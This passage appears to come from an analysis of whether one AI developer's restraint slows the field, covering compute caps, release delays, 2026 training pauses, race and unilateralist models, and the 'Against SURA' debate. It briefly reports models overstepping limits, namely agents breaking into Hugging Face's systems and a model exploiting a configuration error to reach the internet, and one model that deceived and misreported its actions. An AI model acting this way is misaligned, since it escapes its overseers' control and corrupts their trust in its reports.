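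This arithmetic covers only a one-time setback, but a laboratory also uses compute to run the experiments that produce better methods. With half as much compute, it would probably discover them more slowly, and the delay would grow. Researchers would still find some improvements under a cap, however. 80,000 Hours compares a cap to rationing a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine.

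Milder measures would barely slow progress. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* considers laws that require large developers to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test for catastrophic risks. It estimates that these laws would add about 1% to the cost of training, and that outside audits and chips that report their location would add perhaps another 1%. It also estimates that ten times the compute is worth one to two years of progress. On those figures, a 2% increase in cost would set American developers back by three to six days. If the true increase were 10%, the setback would be two to four weeks.

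### Delayed release

In ChinaTalk's second scenario, American laboratories keep training models but hold each one back for longer while they test it. Progress at the frontier doesn't slow, but the public and any rivals hoping to learn from the model have to wait longer for it.

ChinaTalk supposes that learning from American models saves Chinese developers about six months. If American laboratories delayed releasing their models by an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose roughly six months of new models to learn from, so the balance might change little. ChinaTalk thinks the true gap, which includes unreleased models, might even widen.

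Based on the lag figures, an extra six-month hold would put the newest public American model six months behind the old release schedule. Chinese models would be seven months behind that schedule if they lost nothing, and 13 to 14 months behind if they lost every benefit of drafting, so they would trail the public American models by one to eight months. With a 12-month hold, they could be anywhere from five months ahead of the public American models to two months behind. The argument is therefore much stronger for a hold of a few months than for a long one, because Chinese developers can lose only what they were gaining from drafting.

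Withholding a model also prevents some copying that other safeguards miss. OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning. ChinaTalk reports that OpenAI's testers used to recover this reasoning in 54% of attempts and now succeed in under 1%. But customers can still see which files a coding agent edits and which tests it runs. Because the tests show whether the code works, a rival can train on those actions without the hidden reasoning. Much of the known copying has targeted this kind of work. MiniMax's campaign, which focused on coding agents, accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February.

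If one developer held back its releases, theft, gossip and job moves would continue, and vendors could still resell training environments. ChinaTalk's six-month figure covers all forms of drafting, so holding back releases would probably remove somewhat less than that.

The opposing view is that rivals would carry on. According to 80,000 Hours, David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". He is right if Chinese developers keep everything they have gained, since a six-month American halt would reduce a seven-month lead to one month. If those gains vanished at once, the same halt would leave the Chinese 13 to 14 months behind the old American schedule and the Americans six months behind it, so the lead would still be seven or eight months.

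The second case favors ChinaTalk's side too much. During a halt, Chinese developers could keep learning from every American model already on sale, though the benefit would fade over months. The United States would therefore probably lose most of a month's lead for each month of a short halt, much as Sacks assumes, and less for each later month of a longer one.

His view is even stronger when applied to a single American laboratory. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each have their own chips, data and customers, and none needs to copy another to train its next model. If one held back, the others could continue at nearly the same speed.

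### The pauses of 2026

Leading developers held back several times in 2026, and each case is a partial test of the model. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it made its research environments more secure. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August.

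The pause was only partial. OpenAI said it had not halted all research, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that work on products continued. OpenAI also used the time for smaller training runs to study how its models behaved. It began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, less than a week after the large run restarted.

The new safeguards may slow OpenAI more than the pause did. Fortune reports that they add an average of 20% to the compute needed for some parts of training. Assuming one doubling every 3.25 months, the same increase across all training would set OpenAI back by about 26 days, compared with 14 days for the pause. OpenAI's 20% figure is also ten times the 2% that Astral Codex Ten expected safety rules to cost, although it covers only some parts of training.

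Anthropic held back at about the same time. It announced on 31 August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and had halted cyber evaluations by outside parties. It released Claude Fable 5.1 the next day. The company had presumably finished training that model before or during the pause, so the release is weak evidence of how much the pause slowed its progress. Any effect would appear in later models, but outsiders could not separate it from the effects of other changes.

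OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The pause lasted 11 days and covered training and internal use of its most capable models, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, and that OpenAI announced this three weeks later.

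Rivals kept releasing models during OpenAI's pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on the third day, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day before the pause ended. Both companies must have done most of the work on these models before the pause began, so neither release was a response to it.

OpenAI also withheld a finished model. On 28 September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond its permitted tasks. OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer than planned for a new Astra, depending on when in October OpenAI had meant to release GPT-6.1.

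The best public models kept improving in the meantime. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at the time of the November release. OpenAI's September flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 57, and its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 62. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at 65, had both passed the September model before OpenAI replaced it.

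This is what the model predicts for one laboratory with close rivals, but it is weak confirmation because nobody has published a comparable score for GPT-6.1 Astra. If it would have scored 60, its absence hardly affected how capable the best public model was, but if it would have scored 68, customers went without the best model in the world for several weeks. Either way, OpenAI had already built it, so the decision did not hold back the frontier itself.

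The training pauses were too short to measure from outside. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the best score rose from 146.8 in April 2025 to 154.0 in November, or about one point a month. At that rate, even a complete stop of eleven days would lower the score by only about 0.4 of a point, which is too little to detect when the margin of error for a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, spans about six points. Developers also release models weeks or months after training them, and an engineering team can make up two lost weeks by dropping a few experiments or working longer hours.

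Both pauses were also much shorter than the seven weeks that a leader typically stays in front. For pauses that short, the model predicts the same delay whether the nearest rival is seven weeks or seven months behind. Only a pause longer than the leader's lead could show whether rivals would take over the pioneering work at full speed, and no leading developer has yet paused for that long.

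## How rivals respond when one developer holds back

The delay model in the previous section assumed that every rival would keep to its existing plans. Real rivals watch one another, so when one developer holds back, the others may slow down, carry on as before or speed up. Premise (6), that enough actors want to build these models and will not hold back, in effect assumes that nobody slows down.

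Rivals have good commercial reasons to keep going when one developer holds back. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* points out that each week of restraint gives rivals time to release a better model and win over customers, investors and researchers. A rival might even speed up, because a leader's pause makes first place easier to take.

Yet developers have followed a leader's restraint before. Hugging Face, AI21 and Leahy also held back when OpenAI withheld the largest GPT-2. None of them was earning much from language models at the time, so they gave up little income by doing so.

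### One actor is enough

In *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) studied situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. They assumed that all the members want only the common good, but that each relies on their own judgement. Some members will overestimate the benefits of the step. Because one member is enough to take it, the group acts whenever its most optimistic member is in favour, which happens more often than is good for everyone.

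The chance that all actors hold back falls as the group grows. If each of *N* actors independently goes ahead with probability *p*, that chance is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The table uses *p* = 0.1.

| Actors | All hold back | At least one goes ahead | Fall in that chance if one actor is certain to abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 27% | 8 points |
| 10 | 35% | 65% | 4 points |
| 30 | 4% | 96% | 0.5 points |

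One actor's abstention changes the outcome only if that actor would otherwise have gone ahead and nobody else would. The last column shows the probability of this, *p*(1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1). With 30 capable and independent actors, one developer's restraint is very unlikely to change the outcome, much as premise (8) implies.

Developers aren't independent, however. They read the same papers, hire each other's staff and answer to some of the same governments. If they all made the same decision from the same evidence, the chance that all held back would be 90%, however many there were. The true chance is presumably between that figure and the ones in the table.

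Rivals can also learn from one another. *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* discusses a limit of the original result, in which agents do not update on what the others do. A rational developer that saw nine capable rivals decline to release something would suspect that its own estimate was too optimistic. Restraint could therefore have a much larger indirect effect than direct one. Suppose one of ten actors abstains, and its example halves *p*, the chance that each of the other nine goes ahead, to 0.05. The chance that at least one goes ahead falls from 65% to 37%, compared with 61% if the others ignore the example.

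The assumption of pure motives fits developers least well. They also want revenue and prestige, which probably makes *p* much higher than 0.1 and makes them less willing to defer to a cautious rival. If *p* were 0.5, all the actors would hold back only one time in eight, even if there were just three of them.

The claim that "one is enough" is accurate for publishing a method, and for publishing a model's weights, because nobody can recall them. It fits training less well, because a single laboratory would probably advance more slowly than several that learn from one another. Only about a dozen organisations keep pace with the frontier, so *N*, the number of capable actors, is smaller for new capabilities than for old ones.

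Bostrom and his co-authors proposed a "principle of conformity" to discourage members of such a group from acting alone, and published a revised version as *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* criticizes the principle and notes that even its proponents concede that history gives it no clear support. The principle does not count against a unilateral pause, because a developer that pauses does not force others to pause. The curse applies to a developer that continues after the others have judged that they should stop.

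### A race in which caution costs speed

The unilateralist's curse is about whether anyone goes ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how carefully competitors would proceed if they all went ahead.

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0, which means no precautions, and 1, which means total safety.
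2. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so caution costs speed. A large *μ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
3. The winner's system works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
4. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The number *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

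Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team gains by changing its own. In the easiest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team also takes on an extra risk *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the extra risk balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1, and below that maximum doubling the number of teams halves their safety.

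The formulas for all three levels of information give these chances of disaster at full enmity.

| Teams | *μ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 10 | 0% | 1.3% | 10% |
| 5 | 10 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

Adding teams never makes the race safer when capabilities are either completely unknown or completely public. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams increases the risk if *μ* is low but can reduce it if *μ* is high, because at high *μ* only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

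In this model, ignorance of the teams' capabilities is always at least as safe as knowledge of them. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader adopts a safety level of Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead in capability over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a team with a lead of 0.3 adopts a safety level of only 0.3. The same logic applies to Carlsmith's idea of "burning a lead", which means giving up some of a lead to work on safety. A developer can do little of this when its rivals are close.

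Armstrong and colleagues did not ask what happens if one team commits itself to total safety and its rival believes it. Under their assumptions, the answer is encouraging. If two teams with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1 know nobody's capability, both choose *s* = 0.5 in equilibrium, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If one team instead commits to *s* = 1, a rival that chooses *s* wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2. The rival's expected payoff is *s*(1 − *s*²/2), which is highest when *s* is about 0.82. The rival therefore becomes more careful, because it no longer has to skip as many precautions to win. It wins two times in three, and the chance of disaster falls to about 12%.

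That result depends on the rival also fearing a disaster. A company that thought the danger was imaginary would have no reason to use its easier position to be more careful. Much of the argument about restraint is a disagreement about what rivals believe.

Several features of the race model fit language models fairly well. Skipping tests saves time, few teams are near the front, leads are short, and companies can use public benchmarks to see roughly how they compare with each other. But they don't know what their rivals have yet to release, so the real situation is somewhere between private and public information.

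The model's single finishing line fits AI development badly, because the lead has changed hands many times without ending the competition, and a company in third place could also cause a disaster. The model also assumes that teams differ in skill but care equally about safety, which leaves out the main reason Anthropic gives for staying in the race. Suppose that one of five equally matched teams would cause a disaster 10% of the time if it won, and each of the other four 60% of the time. The average risk is 50%. If the careful team leaves, the risk rises to 60%, unless having one fewer rival makes the others more careful.

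### What developers have promised

Developers' promises mostly depend on what other developers do. Anthropic's 2026 policy dropped its earlier pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, and the company now offers to delay only while it believes it has a significant lead. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework in 2025 saying that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed and would have to announce any adjustment publicly, among other conditions. Even with these conditions, such a clause lets one company's lax safeguards lead another to relax its own.

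By contrast, OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. OpenAI itself would have to decide whether a rival met that description.

In conversation, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has gone furthest toward supporting a pause. An interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country paused, and he answered "I think so", adding that the coordination would be hard. Shapira, in *Special Report*, complained that one of DeepMind's policy leads had later gone online and mocked the idea of a coordinated slowdown, which left outsiders unsure whether Hassabis spoke for the company.

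Campaigners have tried to turn such remarks into commitments. In March 2026 a group called StopTheRace.ai planned a protest outside AI companies' offices to ask each company to stop its research if every other company agreed to do the same. Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten reported in *Open Thread 424* that the group had left DeepMind off its route because Hassabis had informally agreed. Anthropic had expressed interest, but its new policy did not include an explicit commitment. Alexander thought the request was reasonable but very unlikely to succeed.

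A developer's promise to stop only if every other developer stops is easy to make but unlikely to take effect. If each of ten companies had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only 35% of the time, by the same arithmetic as the unilateralist's curse. A promise that depended only on the three nearest rivals would have a 73% chance of taking effect. Developers would also need some way to check that the others had stopped.

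In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, employees of AI companies ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the missing technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI research. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the letter in his newsletter as *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees don't ask anyone to slow down now, which probably made the letter easier for OpenAI and Anthropic to endorse.

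Such tools would give companies more information about each other's progress, and in the race model, more information makes the race more dangerous. But the teams in that model cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach. The model is therefore a poor argument against verification.

### The dispute over stopping alone

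In the autumn of 2026 Alexander published "Against SURA", and several people who share his fears about AI attacked it. He uses SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", to mean the position that companies that take the danger seriously must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them. Under this position, their employees should quit, even if they work on safety and think their company is better than its competitors. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects other countries to carry on.

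Alexander considers plans for a global pause, which he calls "Plan A", the best option, but he doubts they will succeed. He therefore wants to protect his fallback, "Plan C", in which careful companies build dangerous systems before anyone else, use their lead to make them safe, and release them just before less careful companies catch up. If the careful companies have closed and their safety researchers have quit, nobody is left to carry out Plan C. He objects that SURA sacrifices this fallback for a somewhat better chance of a global pause.

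In Carlsmith's terms, the developer would burn a lead under Plan C and drop out under SURA. Carlsmith observes that the remaining developers still pose the original danger, which supports Alexander's position here.

But Plan C needs a lead long enough to be worth using up. Alexander puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would work more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka replied that it was extremely wild to expect anyone to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months. No American developer has recently had a lead close to that long over its nearest American rival. The pseudonymous writer CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month.

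Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, accused Alexander of attacking a straw man. He argued in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that the better plan is a limited pause, with training resuming if no other developer follows. A frontier laboratory would announce that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments too. It would define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and offer to adapt the definition as others join. Its staff would move to safety research and products, so it would keep the people needed for Plan C.

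They also disagree about which promise is easier to get. Irving argues that a promise to stop if others do is not always easier than a promise to stop alone, because the conditional promise later requires the company to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals' behaviour and intentions, which companies rarely do. An unconditional pause requires only a decision about the company's own work.

Irving's plan has the same difficulty, since the developer must decide whether anyone has followed. Outsiders cannot see a training run, and OpenAI took three weeks to announce that it had resumed training after its September pause. A rival could also wait quietly for the trial to end. The developer would therefore have to set a deadline in advance and say what would count as following. A developer with a seven-week lead could lose most of it in a six-week trial but would still be able to compete.

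Mowshowitz objected to how Alexander framed the choice. He thinks people building something that might kill everyone should stop, and should tell others to stop, unless they have an extremely good reason to continue. He granted what he called Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well fail and that many of the good outcomes would then come through Plan C. He also accepted that the world should prepare for both a pause and Plan C, but thinks one person or group may still do best to concentrate on a pause.

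He also replied that the effect depends on scale. Plan C would suffer if every careful company closed and every careful employee quit, but a few more resignations or a louder public warning might help both plans. Mowshowitz believes that people who quit major laboratories and raise the alarm help build support for a pause. Alexander disagrees and suspects that SURA harms even Plan A.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin argues that Plan C amounts to the same thing as openly nationalistic calls for America to dominate AI, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good guys rush to build a dangerous technology first. The comparison is unfair to Alexander's intentions, as Buterin largely admits, but rivals respond to what a company does, so a competitor that sees a self-described careful company accelerating has good reason to accelerate too.

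The main disagreement is over how likely other developers are to follow when one holds back, and nobody involved has good evidence. The 2026 pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic don't settle it, because neither company made resuming depend on what others did, so there was no joint pause for rivals to join.

### Leading by example, or by treaty

Dario Amodei wants to slow the field without leaving it. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published in September 2026, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match that commitment. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #197*, OpenAI has since announced that it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators.

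This is the clearest recent case of one leading developer following another's example. But evaluators don't slow a company down much unless it acts on what they find.

In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2", which Mowshowitz quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei explains how he thinks such copying works. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar influence. Anthropic calls this strategy a "race to the top".

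Mowshowitz likes the recruiting tactic but not Anthropic's broader strategy. He says Anthropic is also racing to build more powerful AI, which encourages others to race. He also says Amodei concedes that a company could set a good example from second place. CA23, who is otherwise highly critical of Anthropic, accepts that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices.

Recruiting pressure should work best for practices that take a rival little time to adopt. A company can copy an evaluation scheme to avoid losing good candidates, but if it copied a six-month pause, it would fall behind any rival that kept working. Amodei seems to recognise this limit, because his second essay also sets out five elements that he thinks AI legislation needs. A law would bind companies that don't follow another developer's example, at least within one country.

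The AI Futures Project, a research group that writes detailed scenarios about AI, assumes that one country setting an example will not be enough to make others slow down. Its Plan A centres on a joint regulatory regime with China. In the scenario Alexander describes in *Introducing Plan A*, the American government realises in the late 2020s that it has no control while the race continues, and analysts keep telling it that China will carry on if America slows down alone. The project accepts premise (6) as a description of how rivals behave without an agreement, and proposes an agreement to change their incentives. If the agreement worked, each side would hold back because the other did, and one developer's restraint would matter mostly by making such an agreement more likely.

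### "Someone else will do it anyway"

Suppose premise (8) is true and one developer's restraint would change nothing. People often infer that the developer does nothing wrong by carrying on. The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this inference in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". A scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons may say that someone else would have taken it, and a government may say the same about selling arms to a brutal regime.

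Glover's best-known example concerns a closely related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each steals one villager's lunch of a hundred beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that we should count a tiny contribution as its fraction of the whole harm, not as zero. By this reasoning, a developer that brings a dangerous capability forward by only seven weeks is responsible for those seven weeks.

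Complete replacement is a harder case, because if another bandit would have taken the same bean, refusing to take it saves nothing. The main objection to using this as an excuse is that if each of five developers can truthfully say that the other four would go ahead, all five are excused, even though together they could have prevented the harm. Mowshowitz rejects this excuse outright and accuses Alexander of relying on it.

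A defender can accept that the five are jointly to blame and still ask what one of them should do when the other four won't stop. Glover discussed Solzhenitsyn's line that a person can let the lie come into the world, but not through him. On that view, a person has a reason to stop even if stopping changes nothing, though someone who judges actions only by their results would disagree and might think the refusal self-indulgent.

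Amodei's defence of Anthropic differs from the argument that someone else would build the same thing anyway. He writes that when many actors can build powerful AI, "the 'how' matters enormously", so he is claiming that his company makes the outcome better. That justifies carrying on only if Anthropic is more careful than whoever would take its place and its presence does not push the others to go faster. The argument from replaceability alone works only if the substitute would do the same harm just as soon, and a rival that arrives seven weeks later with different safeguards does not quite meet that condition.
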